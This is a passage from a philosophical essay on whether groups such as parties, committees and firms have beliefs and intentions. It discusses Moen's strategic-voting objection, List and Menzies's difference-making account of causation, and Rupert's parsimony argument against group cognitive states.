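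*Eliminating Group Agency* has a better version, which adds the premises that cutting emissions won't harm the economy and that it won't intolerably restrict liberty. B rejects the economic premise, C rejects the one about liberty, and each accepts everything else. Honest voting would now commit the party to the policy, so B and C do have a motive to lie. But either can stop the policy alone by voting against the premise the other rejects. Denying the science as well is useful only as a precaution against votes they can't foresee. Moen accepts that such cases depend on members not knowing one another's views.

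People do take out unnecessary insurance, so a party like this could exist. List and Pettit show that the same result can arise even if members have no interest in policy. If each member expects the others to vote against *p*, and would rather conform than be honest, they may all vote against *p* even though they all believe it.

I'd expect an outside observer, however, to cope with the party better than Moen suggests.

 

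Moen compares the party to Linda, who refuses to believe that emissions cause warming because she wants to go on consuming as before. Her refusal is easy to understand, and a journalist who expects the party to deny whatever counts against its policies will predict its behaviour fairly well. But the journalist would be wrong about how the party's denial came about, because nobody in the party has talked themselves into believing it.

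Realists disagree about whether that matters. Tollefsen's approach lets an interpreter ignore what goes on inside a group, just as one can ignore a person's brain. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that members' intentional states should be the main evidence for what a group believes. An interpreter who followed this advice would discover the lies, and might decide that the party accepts the science and only pretends not to. Corver's realism can therefore account for Moen's example, but it loses one attraction of the intentional stance, the ability to predict a group without studying its members.

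Moen also takes the example to show that the fiction of group agency has limited use. A theorist who assumes that the party believes what the evidence supports will sometimes be wrong, and will have to look at the members to see why.

### What if the members are honest?

List and Pettit know that members may lie, and say that their theory should work for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient". They want groups to make honesty *incentive compatible*, so that no member can gain by misreporting a judgment, and they suggest two ways to do it.

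A group can choose its procedure to suit its members' concerns, using the premise-based procedure if they care about the premises and the conclusion-based one if they care about the conclusion. Moen answers that the members would then get what they want, which they would have got under another procedure by lying. This remedy also requires the members to share the same concerns.

The group can instead try to change what its members care about. It might persuade them to care about the premises, in which case Moen gives the same answer. Or it might persuade them to value honesty for its own sake, through an ethos in which colleagues admire honest voting and look down on tactical voting. Moen thinks this would work only if members knew one another's real views, wanted one another's approval, and got it by being honest. Honesty seems unlikely to win approval when most members like the result of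 the lie. But judges who have to publish signed reasons probably find it harder to lie about a premise than party members voting in secret do.

Moen concedes that if members did prefer honesty, the procedure would settle the group's attitudes, and we would then have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. Moen shouldn't have conceded this. A clerk can work out the verdict of an honest court from the judges' opinions and the rule they follow. If being able to do this makes the court's mind redundant when B lies, it also does so when B is honest. If it doesn't, B's lying can't make the court's mind redundant either. The case for redundancy has to rest on the general claim that members and their rules explain what groups do. Strategic voting illustrates this claim well, because it shows how much we can miss by ignoring the members, but it isn't what would make the claim true.

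### Neurons, rules and who is in charge

List and Pettit often compare members to neurons. They argue that since we don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron, we needn't explain a firm's behaviour member by member. Moen replies that members, unlike neurons, are strategic agents. We can give a short, familiar explanation of B's vote in terms of what B wanted and expected, but we can't explain what a neuron does that way. Moen also doesn't think that Linda contains smaller agents who are lying to one another. Economists sometimes model self-control as a struggle between a farsighted planner and a series of impulsive doers, but Moen takes such models to be ways of describing one person's strategies.

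The contrast shows that a group is easier to explain through its parts than a person is, but not that agents can't make up a larger agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, counts a hive of bees as an agent made of agents, although each bee acts more or less mechanically. Pettit agrees with Moen that people differ from bees in that they keep a group going by knowingly playing their parts, even if some do so only because they need the wages.

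Moen's explanations also mention the procedure. B's lie makes no sense unless B knows that the court will deduce its verdict from the premises. Moen says that the procedure belongs to the members' environment and not to the party's, and so can't explain the party's behaviour as an agent. But something can be in the environment of a part and still belong to the whole, just as each cell's environment includes other cells of the same body. A realist may therefore count the procedure as part of how the group thinks. This doesn't establish realism, because a rule about counting votes is not itself a belief or a desire.

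Pettit replies to Moen in a footnote that "the members of the group remain ultimately in charge". Pettit calls a group's voice autonomous because members' views on an issue don't automatically settle the group's view on it, and because members must choose how to resolve any conflict. Moen takes autonomy to mean that the group controls its attitudes independently of its members. Groups could easily be autonomous in Pettit's sense but not in Moen's. Pettit therefore defends group agency against the charge that members are really in control, but leaves open whether that agency is redundant.

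The philosopher Kendy Hess also rejects the choice between members and group. *Constituted Group Agents* (Berrutti Bartesaghi, 2026) starts from Hess's view that a group agent is a material object, not a mind separate from its members. On this view, the members' actions, as coordinated by the organisation's structures, are the organisation's actions. A detailed account of the members' behaviour then explains how the organisation acts, and doesn't show that it fails to act. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from B's lie that the party did nothing. It is less effective against the argument from parsimony, since Moen can agree that the party acted and still ask why we should credit it with a belief.

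Pettit's account is more helpful here. He says that a group agent must be disposed to adjust its attitudes to new circumstances in ways that survive changes in its membership. It can also commit itself. When an authorised spokesperson announces what a company intends, the announcement makes it the company's intention, and the company can't later plead that it was mistaken about its own mind. If B and C resign after the vote and their successors go on defending the party's position, B's motive for lying explains how the party came to hold the position but not why it still does. To explain that, a critic would have to appeal to the successors' reasons for going along with it.

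## Can a group's attitude explain what its members' attitudes leave unexplained?

Realists have a second and stronger argument, which doesn't depend on groups overruling their members. They grant that the members and their rules produce everything a group does, and that someone who knew enough about them could have predicted all of it. But someone can know exactly how something came about and still not know what it depended on. Suppose a firm has decided to pull out of a country, and Anna, a manager there, gives notice on the lease of a shop. If Anna had been ill, a colleague would have given notice instead. Someone who knew all about Anna's morning but nothing about the firm's decision would expect the firm to have kept the shop in that case.

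### Do the members do all the causing?

The argument faces an objection that philosophers first raised about individual minds. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and does. The intention depends on the firing of neurons, and the firing is enough to move the arm, so there seems to be nothing left for the intention to cause. This is the *causal exclusion problem*, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made famous. It rests on the principle that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* puts it. Anyone who holds that the intention is distinct from the firing must then give up either the principle or the idea that intentions move arms.

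List's *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) describes the social version, in which members make the group's decisions and carry them out, so all the causation happens among them and a "corporate intention" distinct from their states can't cause anything. Realists need an answer, because Rupert accepts group mental states only if they cause something.

The answer in *Group Agency* uses a model that Pettit had developed with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Water boils in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks because a particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond in it. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have done the same, because water at that temperature contains a great many fast molecules. The temperature more or less guaranteed that some molecule would crack the glass. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature *programs* for the crack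 and the molecule *implements* it. A *program explanation* cites a higher-level property whose presence ensures that some lower-level cause will produce the effect. In the same way, the firm's decision programs for the end of the lease, and Anna implements it. Programming and implementing are different kinds of causation, so one doesn't exclude the other.

This explains why we learn something from hearing about the temperature even when we already know about the molecule. It is less satisfying as an answer to Kim, who could agree that the temperature is relevant and still say that only the molecule caused anything. The dispute would then be partly about how to use the word "cause". List still thinks the answer works for anyone who accepts the model, but now prefers an answer that needs only one kind of causation.

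### Causes at the right grain

That answer comes from List and Peter Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). They start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. The presence of *F* makes a difference to the presence of *G* if and only if two conditionals are true:

- the *positive conditional*: if *F* were present, *G* would be present;
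- the *negative conditional*: if *F* were absent, *G* would be absent.

Both conditionals are about what happens in the situations most like the actual one. List and Menzies adapt the philosopher David Lewis's theory of such conditionals. Lewis counted the positive conditional as true whenever *F* and *G* are both actually present. List and Menzies drop this rule and require *G* to accompany *F* in other very similar situations too.

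Their example of a drug shows why. Doses of 150 mg or more cure an illness, and smaller doses don't. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" is too broad to be the cause, since a similar patient who took 100 mg would have stayed ill. Under Lewis's rule, the positive conditional "if the patient had taken more than 50 mg, the patient would have recovered" would still be true, just because this patient did both. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would also have worked. A dose of at least 150 mg made the difference.

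The philosopher Stephen Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it is at the right level of detail. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color was enough to cause the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at scarlet too, so the target's redness is the better candidate for the cause.

List and Menzies take their monkey example from experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded single neurons in a brain region where monkeys encode plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same rate. So if the actual sequence had not occurred, another could have realised the same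 intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The actual sequence therefore fails the negative conditional, while the intention passes both conditionals.

List and Menzies call the link between the intention and the reaching *realisation-insensitive*, because the monkey would have reached even if slightly different neural activity had realised its intention. They prove that a higher-level cause of this kind always excludes its exact realiser as a difference-making cause. This reverses Kim's problem, since the mental state now excludes the neural one. A lower-level property can also exclude a higher-level one. If the pigeon pecked only at crimson, crimson would be the cause and red would not. And if the effect depends on both the higher-level state and its exact realisation, both are causes. Whether one level excludes the other therefore depends on the system and cannot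 be settled from the meaning of "cause" alone.

Kim replies that real causation is *production*, something stronger than one thing depending on another. List and Menzies answer that nobody has said clearly what production is. If it just means being sufficient for the effect, it is too weak, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but doesn't cause it. This challenge seems fair, though it doesn't rule out a better account of production. It won't persuade a critic who thinks that causes must act on things. Difference-making is the more useful notion for someone who wants to know what a group's behaviour depends on.

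### Sixteen ways to file an application

Suppose a firm's three-member committee decides whether to apply for patents. It files an application if and only if it accepts that the invention is new (*p*) and that it would sell (*q*), and it uses the premise-based procedure. As in the contract case, A accepts both premises, B only *p*, and C only *q*. The committee therefore accepts "*p* and *q*" and files.

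Sixteen of the 64 possible profiles would have had this result. The table compares four candidates for what made the difference.

| Candidate cause | If present, would the committee file? | If absent, would it not file? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly this profile | yes | **not always** |
| A majority accepts *p* | **not always** | yes |
| Majorities accept *p* and *q* | yes | yes |
| The committee accepts "*p* and *q*" | yes | yes |

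The exact profile is like the dose of exactly 150 mg. It consists of six judgments, one by each member on each premise. If C had also accepted *p*, or B had also accepted *q*, the profile would have been different but the committee would still have filed. Changing any of the other four judgments would have stopped it. The result is less fragile under some of the other profiles. If all three members accept both premises, no single change would stop the filing. Across the sixteen profiles, half of the possible single changes leave the committee filing.

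Whether the exact profile makes a difference depends on which changes count as close to what actually happened. If everyone on the committee had a firm view except A, who hesitated over *q*, the closest alternative is one in which A rejects *q* and the committee doesn't file, so the exact profile makes a difference too. It would also make a difference if the committee required unanimity, because only one profile would then lead to an application. List accepts that such cases exist but denies that they threaten realism, since the committee's judgment still makes a difference in them.

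List gives three reasons to think that, in typical cases, the corporate intention makes the difference and the members' attitudes need not. First, as just illustrated, many profiles lead to the same corporate attitude and action. Second, usually no single member is pivotal. This is plausible for a meeting of shareholders, but not for a committee of three, where somebody could have stopped the application under fifteen of the sixteen profiles. Third, the group may have an attitude that no member shares, as in the case of the workers and their pay.

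### The same facts, less finely described

The three reasons count against particular candidates (an exact profile, a pivotal vote, or an individual who wants what the group wants), but not against "majorities accept *p* and *q*". This is a fact about the members, and under the premise-based procedure it holds exactly when the committee accepts the conclusion, so it passes every test that the committee's judgment passes. The description is also short and uncontrived, and it would be no longer for a committee of three hundred.

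The main difficulty for the argument from levels is that finding the right grain rules out descriptions with too much or too little detail, but doesn't rule out all descriptions of members. In List and Menzies's own example, the right answer was "at least 150 mg", which is still an amount of the drug, so we don't conclude that something other than the drug cured the patient.

A realist can reply that the same difficulty arises for the monkey. Andersen's program used firing rates, which describe the same neurons more coarsely than exact sequences of firing do, and each intention has its own distinctive pattern of rates. If "majorities accept *p* and *q*" makes the committee's judgment redundant, then the pattern of firing rates should make the monkey's intention redundant, and by the same reasoning everyone's intentions. That conclusion is hard to accept, which counts against treating the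 committee's judgment as redundant.

The comparison is a good one, but List and Menzies take for granted that the monkey has an intention and ask whether it causes anything, while the existence of the committee's attitude is in dispute. A conditional that begins "if the corporate intention were absent" can't establish that there was one. List argues separately, from the needs of social science, that groups are agents, and only then uses difference-making to show that their intentions control what they do. So if group attitudes exist, the account protects them from Kim's objection.

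The comparison also leaves out Moen's point that members, unlike neurons, are agents themselves. A majority that accepts *p* consists of people with beliefs, so an explanation that cites the members is already psychological. List concedes in a footnote that individual and group agency may not be entirely separate levels, because there are intentional agents at both. When a person sues a company, List suggests, we should treat the company as a single agent and ignore its inner workings, but we may have to stop treating it as an agent for a while if we want to understand them.

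### Holism without minds

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, ask more generally when a social phenomenon calls for a *holistic* explanation, one that cites properties of a society or an institution without reducing them to facts about individuals. Three conditions have to hold. One can describe the system both at the level of individuals and at a higher level. Many different arrangements of individuals can realise the same higher-level property. And the causal relations between higher-level properties are robust, meaning they survive changes in how individuals realise those properties. If the relations aren't robust, because the outcome depends on exactly who did what, an explanation in terms of individuals is the right one. On their account, the old dispute between individualists and holists should be decided case by case, and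 they draw their cases from ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

The patent committee appears to meet all three conditions, but so do many things that nobody would credit with a mind. Whether a rumour crosses a town may depend on how many acquaintances people have on average, and hardly at all on who knows whom. The average is a higher-level property, many different patterns of friendship could realise it, and its effect on the rumour is robust, but it isn't a belief. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely go to war with one another. If that is true whoever the voters and ministers are, being a democracy may explain the peace holistically, but it isn't a mental state either.

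A critic of group minds can therefore be a holist. Moen or Rupert could agree that we need to talk about rules, structures and majorities, and that a list of individual opinions could not replace such talk, while denying that any of these things is an attitude. The realist who argues from holism to group attitudes must also show that the robust higher-level property behaves like a belief or an intention.

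### What survives a change of rules

Suppose now that the committee sometimes uses the conclusion-based procedure instead of the premise-based one, perhaps because it is in a hurry. There are then 128 combinations of a profile and a procedure, and the committee files in 26 of them, 16 under the premise-based procedure and 10 under the conclusion-based one. Majorities accept each premise in 32 combinations, but in six of these the committee votes directly on the conclusion, only one member supports it, and the committee does not file. "Majorities accept *p* and *q*" is therefore no longer specific enough to be what makes the difference to whether the committee files.

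A better description of the members would be "either the committee is voting on the premises and majorities accept both, or it is voting on the conclusion and a majority accepts that". If the chair sometimes decides alone, this description needs a third part, whereas "the committee accepts the conclusion" needs no changes. This gives the realist an advantage, but only for groups whose procedures vary. If the committee has voted on the premises for forty years and nobody has considered doing anything else, a situation in which it votes on the conclusion is not a close one, and it is enough to say that majorities accept both premises.

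The effects can vary too. Once the firm has accepted that the invention is new and would sell, it may also budget for a factory, warn off a competitor and turn down a low offer for the rights. If it later gives up manufacturing and decides to live off licences, the same judgment will lead it to look for buyers. We expect this of a belief, which leads to different actions when combined with different desires. The average number of acquaintances in a town doesn't combine with desires in this way. The more ways a group can arrive at a judgment and act on it, the less attractive it becomes to describe each route from votes to actions separately.

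In 2014, Pettit gave three arguments against the view that group agents are *theoretical fictions*, meaning posits that a theory of the social world could do without. The arguments appeal to invariance, selection and interaction.

The patent committee illustrates *invariance*. A group may keep the same purpose while its members, their opinions and their roles change. Someone who followed only the individuals would see a series of events and might not notice that they all served the same end. If group agents were dispensable fictions, we could stop referring to them without losing anything of explanatory value, but we would seem to lose this invariant pattern.

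A realist can argue from *selection*, saying that a group's attitude helps to explain why it has members with certain attitudes. A firm that means to expand abroad hires people who speak other languages, promotes those who like travelling, and loses those who don't. Their attitudes explain what the firm does next, but the firm's aim helps to explain why they are there. A critic will reply that a personnel manager did the hiring for the manager's own reasons, that the same is true of whoever appointed the manager, and so on back to the founders, who may have died long ago. The realist also still has to show that an aim did the selecting, because selection can happen without a mind, as when cold winters favour animals with thick fur.

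The *interaction* argument concerns people who have to deal with the group. An inventor who negotiates with a firm will ask for its reasons, point out that its offer contradicts what it said in May, and expect it to keep its promises after its negotiator has retired. This would be odd behaviour towards a crowd, but it usually works with a firm. The argument is meant to show that treating the group as an agent is more than a theorist's device, because people who do it get answers. Of the three arguments, it is probably the easiest for a fictionalist to accommodate. The firm's employees know that outsiders treat it as an agent, and they have good reasons to play along, so the inventor would get the same answers if the firm's agency were a fiction that the employees consistently maintained.

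Invariance is the strongest of the three. To match it, a critic has to find something about the members that stays the same when the votes, the rules and the actions change. An obvious candidate is the attitude of the people who work for the firm. However the committee reached its judgment, they now take it to be the firm's position that the invention is worth patenting, and they act accordingly. This attitude resembles the going along that Sylvan describes, and it survives a change of procedure as well as the committee's judgment does. New employees acquire it from their colleagues or from the minutes. It also seems to be present whenever the firm acts on the judgment, so a test of difference-making will again fail to separate the attitude from the judgment.

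But employees don't always know what their firm's position is. Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, observes that people may create a corporation's commitments and conform to them just by doing their jobs, without being in a position to see what those commitments are. Suppose a bank's application forms, bonus scheme and approval limits all happen to favour short loans over long ones. The bank turns down long loans year after year, although nobody there has ever wondered whether they are a bad risk. The critic can't explain this by citing the employees' beliefs about the bank's position, because they have no such beliefs. An explanation that leaves out the bank's "belief" has to cite the forms, the bonuses and the limits instead, and it will need revising whenever the bank replaces one of them with another that has the same effect.

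So the bank looks like a better case for the realist than the patent committee. But "belief" seems a doubtful word for what the bank has, since a bank can lean towards short loans without representing anything about risk. The committee does have a definite judgment, with written reasons, but its members know what that judgment is, so it is easy to explain what the committee does in terms of their attitudes. The realist's best hope is a group that seems to have a judgment of its own but whose behaviour is hard to explain in this way. If long loans became safer, and the bank's lending shifted towards them through many small adjustments by people who never considered the question, it would be tempting to say that the bank had changed its mind.

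## Why does Rupert think group cognitive states are superfluous?

Rupert explains what a group does by citing what its members think and the physical things they handle and pass to one another, such as forms. For example, a bank might turn down every application for a long loan because a clerk reads each one, enters some figures on a form, compares the total with a limit, and perhaps thinks about a bonus. None of the clerks has to believe that long loans are a bad risk. If such an explanation of the bank's lending is complete, a belief held by the bank itself is superfluous.

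Rupert has argued against group cognitive states since 2005, when he claimed that typical groups lack mental representations of the kind that cognitive scientists posit in people. *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (Rupert 2011) reviews two arguments for group cognition, one from effects that no individual intended and one from functional similarities between groups and individual minds. It also discusses a general argument against group cognition based on parsimony (Ockham's razor). *Group minds and explanatory simplicity* (Sprevak and Statham 2015) quotes the central claim of the parsimony argument, that there always seem to be "complete causal explanations couched in terms of the cognitive states of individuals" and physical structures.

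In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert gives the argument two premises:

1. Unless somebody can show that group cognitive states cause something that nothing else explains, or has an independent reason to think they exist, the provisional verdict should be that groups have none.
2. Nobody can show this, and nobody has such a reason.

The tentative conclusion follows from the premises, so a realist has to deny one of them. The first is a fairly modest rule about the burden of proof, and most of the dispute is about the second. The conclusion is also modest, because Rupert doesn't deny that groups have other properties that cause things. *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (Rupert 2019) mentions a terrace that collapses under the weight of a group. He could also accept that people's average number of acquaintances affects the spread of a rumour.

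### How Microsoft hired Sally

Suppose Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system. Rupert suggests that this intention might explain the hiring of new staff, and imagines a recent recruit called Sally. She has received a letter offering her a job, has a key to an office on the Microsoft campus, and is paid from an account in the name of Microsoft Corporation. People in human resources talked to one another, each member of a hiring committee voted to make the offer, somebody sent the letter, and presumably somebody else set up the payments. Rupert concludes that it would be gratuitous to add an intention of Microsoft as a single entity to this explanation.

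The example favors Rupert. The committee's votes can explain why Microsoft hired Sally rather than another good programmer, but an intention to develop an operating system never could. A realist would do better to ask why the company was hiring programmers at all, and why it would have hired someone else if Sally had turned the job down. The votes for Sally don't explain that, but other facts about the staff might, for example that some executives wanted a new operating system and told the committee to fill the post.

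Sprevak and Statham describe what a fuller explanation would contain. The executives believe the company needs a new system and want it within three years. They divide the work into parts, such as graphics and compatibility with existing hardware, and give each to a group of programmers. One programmer believes that the user interface will take two years and that a particular programming language would suit it best. The explanation also has to cover the memos, emails and video calls people use to tell one another what they think, the computers they store things on, and the company's departments, hierarchy and rules.

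Rupert argues that individuals' attitudes can explain a group's decision even when it contradicts its members' beliefs. He imagines an appeal court whose judges all vote to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes that the defendant is guilty. One judge may feel bound by precedent, another may fear a riot if the defendant goes free, and another may think that courts should follow a premise-based procedure. These reasons explain the votes, and the votes explain the ruling. Rupert complains that List and Pettit argue as if their critics could cite only *first-order* attitudes, such as the belief that the defendant is guilty, when people also have *higher-order* attitudes about how their group should make decisions.

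Sylvan suggests that a group's belief consists in its members' going along with something. But the workers went along with the pay sacrifice only after the company had decided on it, so their going along could not have caused the decision. Attitudes such as a judge's respect for precedent avoid this difficulty because they come before the vote and can help cause it.

### Would the razor remove Sally's mind too?

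The cognitive scientists Goldstone and Gureckis (2009) argue that researchers need concepts for whole groups. They cite a simulation by Thomas Schelling, in which dimes and pennies stood for two classes of people. Each coin moved only if it was in a clear minority, for instance if fewer than 30% of its neighbours belonged to its own class. Sharply segregated neighbourhoods soon formed, although no individual was trying to live in one. Nobody could state this result without the concept of segregation.

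Rupert can accept this, because segregation isn't a mental state. He disagrees with Goldstone and Gureckis about whether to explain what groups do by citing only individuals and their interactions. They think this is often possible but not intellectually productive, partly because individuals have parts too. Cognitive scientists accept that neurons produce behaviour but don't insist on explaining all behaviour neuron by neuron.

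Rupert turns this remark into an objection to his own argument. A complete explanation of how Sally writes a program could, at least in principle, mention only her neurons. The reasoning that removed Microsoft's intention would then make her beliefs and intentions superfluous too. According to the objection, that conclusion is absurd, so the reasoning must be flawed.

Part of his answer is that we have independent evidence of individual minds, which is why the first premise has its second clause. Each of us seems to know from our own case that we have thoughts. Rupert doesn't want to rely on this too heavily, because psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they did something. But someone who is wrong about *which* motive they had may still be right that they had one. He adds that people may predict others' behavior by imagining themselves in the same situation, which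 requires some access to their own thinking. If people instead apply an everyday theory of the mind to one another, the success of that theory is evidence for the beliefs it posits.

A realist can use this last point. The inventor who negotiates with a firm applies the same everyday theory to the firm, usually successfully. If success is evidence that Sally has beliefs, it should be some evidence that the firm has them too. People would probably lack first-person evidence of their group's mind even if the group had one. Goldstone and Gureckis suggest that we may be no more able to tell whether our groups are conscious than a bee is to understand its hive's decisions. The lack of first-person evidence is therefore hardly evidence against group minds, though it does leave them without that support.

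### One burglar or two?

Rupert puts more weight on a distinction between two kinds of elimination. *Intra-domain elimination* removes some instances of a kind that a science already accepts, because other instances of it explain the data. *Inter-domain elimination* removes the whole kind, because another science can explain the same events without it. If one burglar could have taken everything missing from a house, detectives shouldn't posit a second, but it doesn't follow that they should also drop the first and talk only about moving particles.

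Only inter-domain elimination threatens Sally's beliefs, and Rupert thinks that psychology survives it because many different arrangements of neurons can realise the same belief. A pattern that is simple in psychological terms may therefore be a jumble in neural ones. Microsoft's intention is more like the second burglar, because psychologists already accept beliefs and intentions, and those of the employees seem to explain everything the company does.

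Rupert later used this distinction against List and Pettit's comparison of group members with neurons, and to answer Himmelreich, who thought Rupert should have drawn on the literature about causal exclusion. Rupert replied that this literature is about relations between different sets of properties, such as mental and neural ones, whereas group beliefs and individual beliefs are supposed to be the same kind of thing.

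This reply is too quick, because List and Menzies's test for causes applies within a domain as well as across domains. "Exactly 150 mg" and "at least 150 mg" both describe doses of a drug, and we can still use the test to choose between them. A realist can therefore compare a committee's judgment with its members' votes even if both belong to psychology. This comparison may not help the realist much, since "majorities accept *p* and *q*" also passed the test.

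The philosopher Bryce Huebner has a better objection, because it concerns two levels that both belong to psychology. Cognitive scientists posit representations in parts of a person's mind, and these *sub-personal* representations can have the same content as the person's own beliefs. Suppose a part of Sally's mind represents a cup as within reach, and this is enough to explain why her hand moves towards it. Her own belief that the cup is within reach then looks as superfluous as Microsoft's intention.

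Rupert accepts the consequence. He says individual cognition is just the activity of the mechanisms that make up a person's cognitive system, and there are no personal states distinct from collections of sub-personal ones. This is consistent, but the realist can reply that if Sally's belief can be a collection of states of her mechanisms, Microsoft's intention may be a collection of states of its employees and their equipment. Rupert would have to explain why one collection is a cognitive state and the other isn't. It wouldn't help to repeat that the parts account for everything the group does, because Sally's mechanisms also account for everything she does.

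### Patterns, realisers and true sentences

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker asked why distinctive patterns in groups shouldn't support group minds, if distinctive patterns in persons support psychology. Rupert answers that a pattern calls for a new domain only if any explanation from existing domains would be awkward, lumping together facts that have little in common. He thinks the patterns in groups are straightforward combinations of patterns in individuals.

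That is plausible for Sally's hiring. It is less plausible for the patent committee with changing rules, where the member-level description needed a separate part for each procedure, and even less plausible for the bank, where the explanation combined application forms, a bonus scheme and approval limits. Such combinations can be more or less awkward, and Rupert doesn't say how awkward they must be to matter.

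Mark Sprevak suggested that individual cognitive states might *realise* group ones, as neural states are supposed to realise beliefs, so that we could accept both. Rupert replies that philosophers introduced realisation to explain how different domains fit together, and that using it within a single domain only muddies the picture. (He suspects that realisation ties two sets of states too closely together for either to be autonomous, but he sets this aside as an idiosyncratic view.)

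But scientists do accept wholes that are the same kind of thing as their parts. Goldstone and Gureckis mention the volvox, a tiny green alga that one can view as a single organism or as a collection of single-celled organisms. Both descriptions belong to biology. Similarly, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, which in turn runs a game. Both are programs, and nobody would conclude that the game doesn't exist because the imitation explains every dot on the screen. These examples don't show that groups have minds, but they show that this sort of relation can hold within one domain without confusion.

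Chris Heathwood and Harold Hodes objected to Rupert's view by asking how it could be true that Microsoft intends to develop an operating system if Microsoft has no such intention. Rupert answers that facts about employees alone could make the sentence about Microsoft true, as in his comparison to the average family of 3.14 persons. Ludwig argues similarly in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that when we say a group solved a problem, we imply only that several agents brought the solution about, even if none of them could have done it alone.

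The comparison with families answers the objection, but it doesn't show that companies lack intentions. No family could have 3.14 members, but it isn't obviously impossible for a company to have an intention. So the Microsoft sentence could be true in the way Rupert describes or because Microsoft has an intention, and we can't tell which from its grammar.

### An exemption for wholes

Rupert raises what may be the most serious difficulty for his argument. The mass of a rigid body is the sum of the masses of its parts, and perhaps only the parts' masses cause anything. Physicists still say the body has a mass, because their theory of mass entails that it does. Rupert says such instances might get "an ontological free pass". If the best theory of individual cognition entailed that anything with a certain structure has cognitive states, and some groups had that structure, their cognitive states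 might get a free pass too. We would then have an independent reason to believe in group cognitive states, and the second premise would be false.

This restricts intra-domain elimination considerably. The second burglar would be a separate person, so detectives who leave him out posit one fewer thing. But a body isn't separate from its parts, and both sides agree that a group consists of its members and the way they are organised. One therefore has to know whether the theory of cognition already covers groups before cutting a group's cognitive states as redundant.

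Rupert doubts that groups resemble people closely enough for similarity to support realism about group cognitive states. Typical groups don't seem to have the kind of representations that explain individual cognition, or much like a short-term memory that holds a few items at a time. A slight resemblance wouldn't be enough, because cognitive states in people interact with one another in many ways. Rupert concludes that realists who give up on showing that group states do explanatory work can't rely on similarity instead, though he says he isn't inferring from the differences that groups have no cognitive states. But if the realist's best hope is that group states can be accepted without doing explanatory work, the dispute depends on what makes a state cognitive, which the argument from parsimony can't settle.

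### What counts as cognition

People often behave differently in groups, but Rupert argues that contributing to intelligent behaviour in this way doesn't make a group cognitive. A tree also contributes to intelligent behaviour when somebody looks at it and starts talking about its biology. *Group-Level Cognition* draws a related distinction between the claim that groups have a psychology and the *social manifestation thesis*, which is roughly that individuals think in some ways only as members of a group. If jurors reason more carefully together than alone, that supports the thesis about individuals but doesn't show that the jury has a mind.

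To exclude the tree, Rupert proposes that a state is cognitive if and only if it is a state of a mechanism in a relatively persisting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. He calls such a set a *cognitive architecture*. Sally's includes her working memory and whatever mechanisms she uses to process language and recognise objects. The criterion doesn't depend on whether scientists model the mind as a computer, a neural network or a dynamical system. By 2019 Rupert was inclined to treat a criterion of this sort as necessary for cognition but not sufficient.

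Rupert calls it an open empirical question whether groups have cognitive architectures. Microsoft has lasted for decades, its departments work together, and it produces operating systems, which might suggest that it has one. But Rupert gives two reasons for doubt. First, it is hard to find intelligent behaviour by a group that needs explaining in this way. Second, Ockham's razor applies to architectures too, so if the employees' architectures already account for the data, we shouldn't posit another for the company.

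Sprevak and Statham reply that the realist doesn't have to add a cognitive architecture to the member-level explanation. Any member-level explanation of how Microsoft develops an operating system must describe the company's organisation, including the executives, the teams, the stores of information and the rules that connect them. The realist can say that this organisation is the company's cognitive architecture. Both explanations then include the same organisation, and the two sides disagree about whether to call it cognitive.

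This seems right, and it weakens the second of Rupert's doubts. He can still deny that the company's organisation is a cognitive architecture, but he can't say that it explains nothing, because his own explanation relies on it. If anything is still redundant, it is the particular beliefs and intentions that the realist ascribes to the company. Whether these make an explanation less simple depends on how one measures simplicity.

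### Can a group do anything without its members doing it?

While comparing groups with people, Rupert notices a difference in how they act. A person might warn the police by flipping a light switch, and flip the switch by reaching for it. The chain stops there, because the reaching depends on a fairly independent motor routine and not on any further action. When a group acts, the chain runs on into the actions of its members, each of whom has a decision-making system and motor routines of their own. In a footnote, Rupert suggests turning this into a separate argument:

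1. A system can act intentionally only by way of its own *basic actions*, which are actions that don't consist in carrying out some other intentional action.
2. Groups have no basic actions, because they do everything through the basic actions of other intentional systems.
3. So groups don't act intentionally.

If this argument worked, it would establish much more than the razor does, because no new evidence about what groups do could show that they are agents. But it is unclear whose actions count as "other" ones. When Anna sends a letter to end the lease on the shop, the firm gives notice. If only the firm's own actions count, there may be no other action by which it gives notice. Giving notice would then be a basic action of the firm, and the second premise would be false. If Anna's actions count as well, the second premise is true, but the first then implies that nothing can act entirely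 through other agents, which realists deny.

Rupert applies the argument only to typical groups, and he allows that an automated factory might carry out a corporation's actions much as a body carries out a person's. So if the firm replaced Anna with a program that sent its letters, the argument would no longer rule out the firm giving notice intentionally. But it would be strange if a company could acquire intentions by automating its letters.

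### Which science do firms belong to?

Intra-domain elimination requires that a firm's attitudes and its employees' attitudes belong to the same domain. Rupert takes that domain to be psychology, or perhaps cognitive science. But List's argument for realism starts from theories of how firms behave in markets, and an economist may model a firm as pursuing profit without mentioning its employees. If each science is a domain, the firm's preferences belong to economics and its managers' preferences belong to psychology. Eliminating the firm's preferences would then be inter-domain elimination, which was not supposed to threaten psychology.

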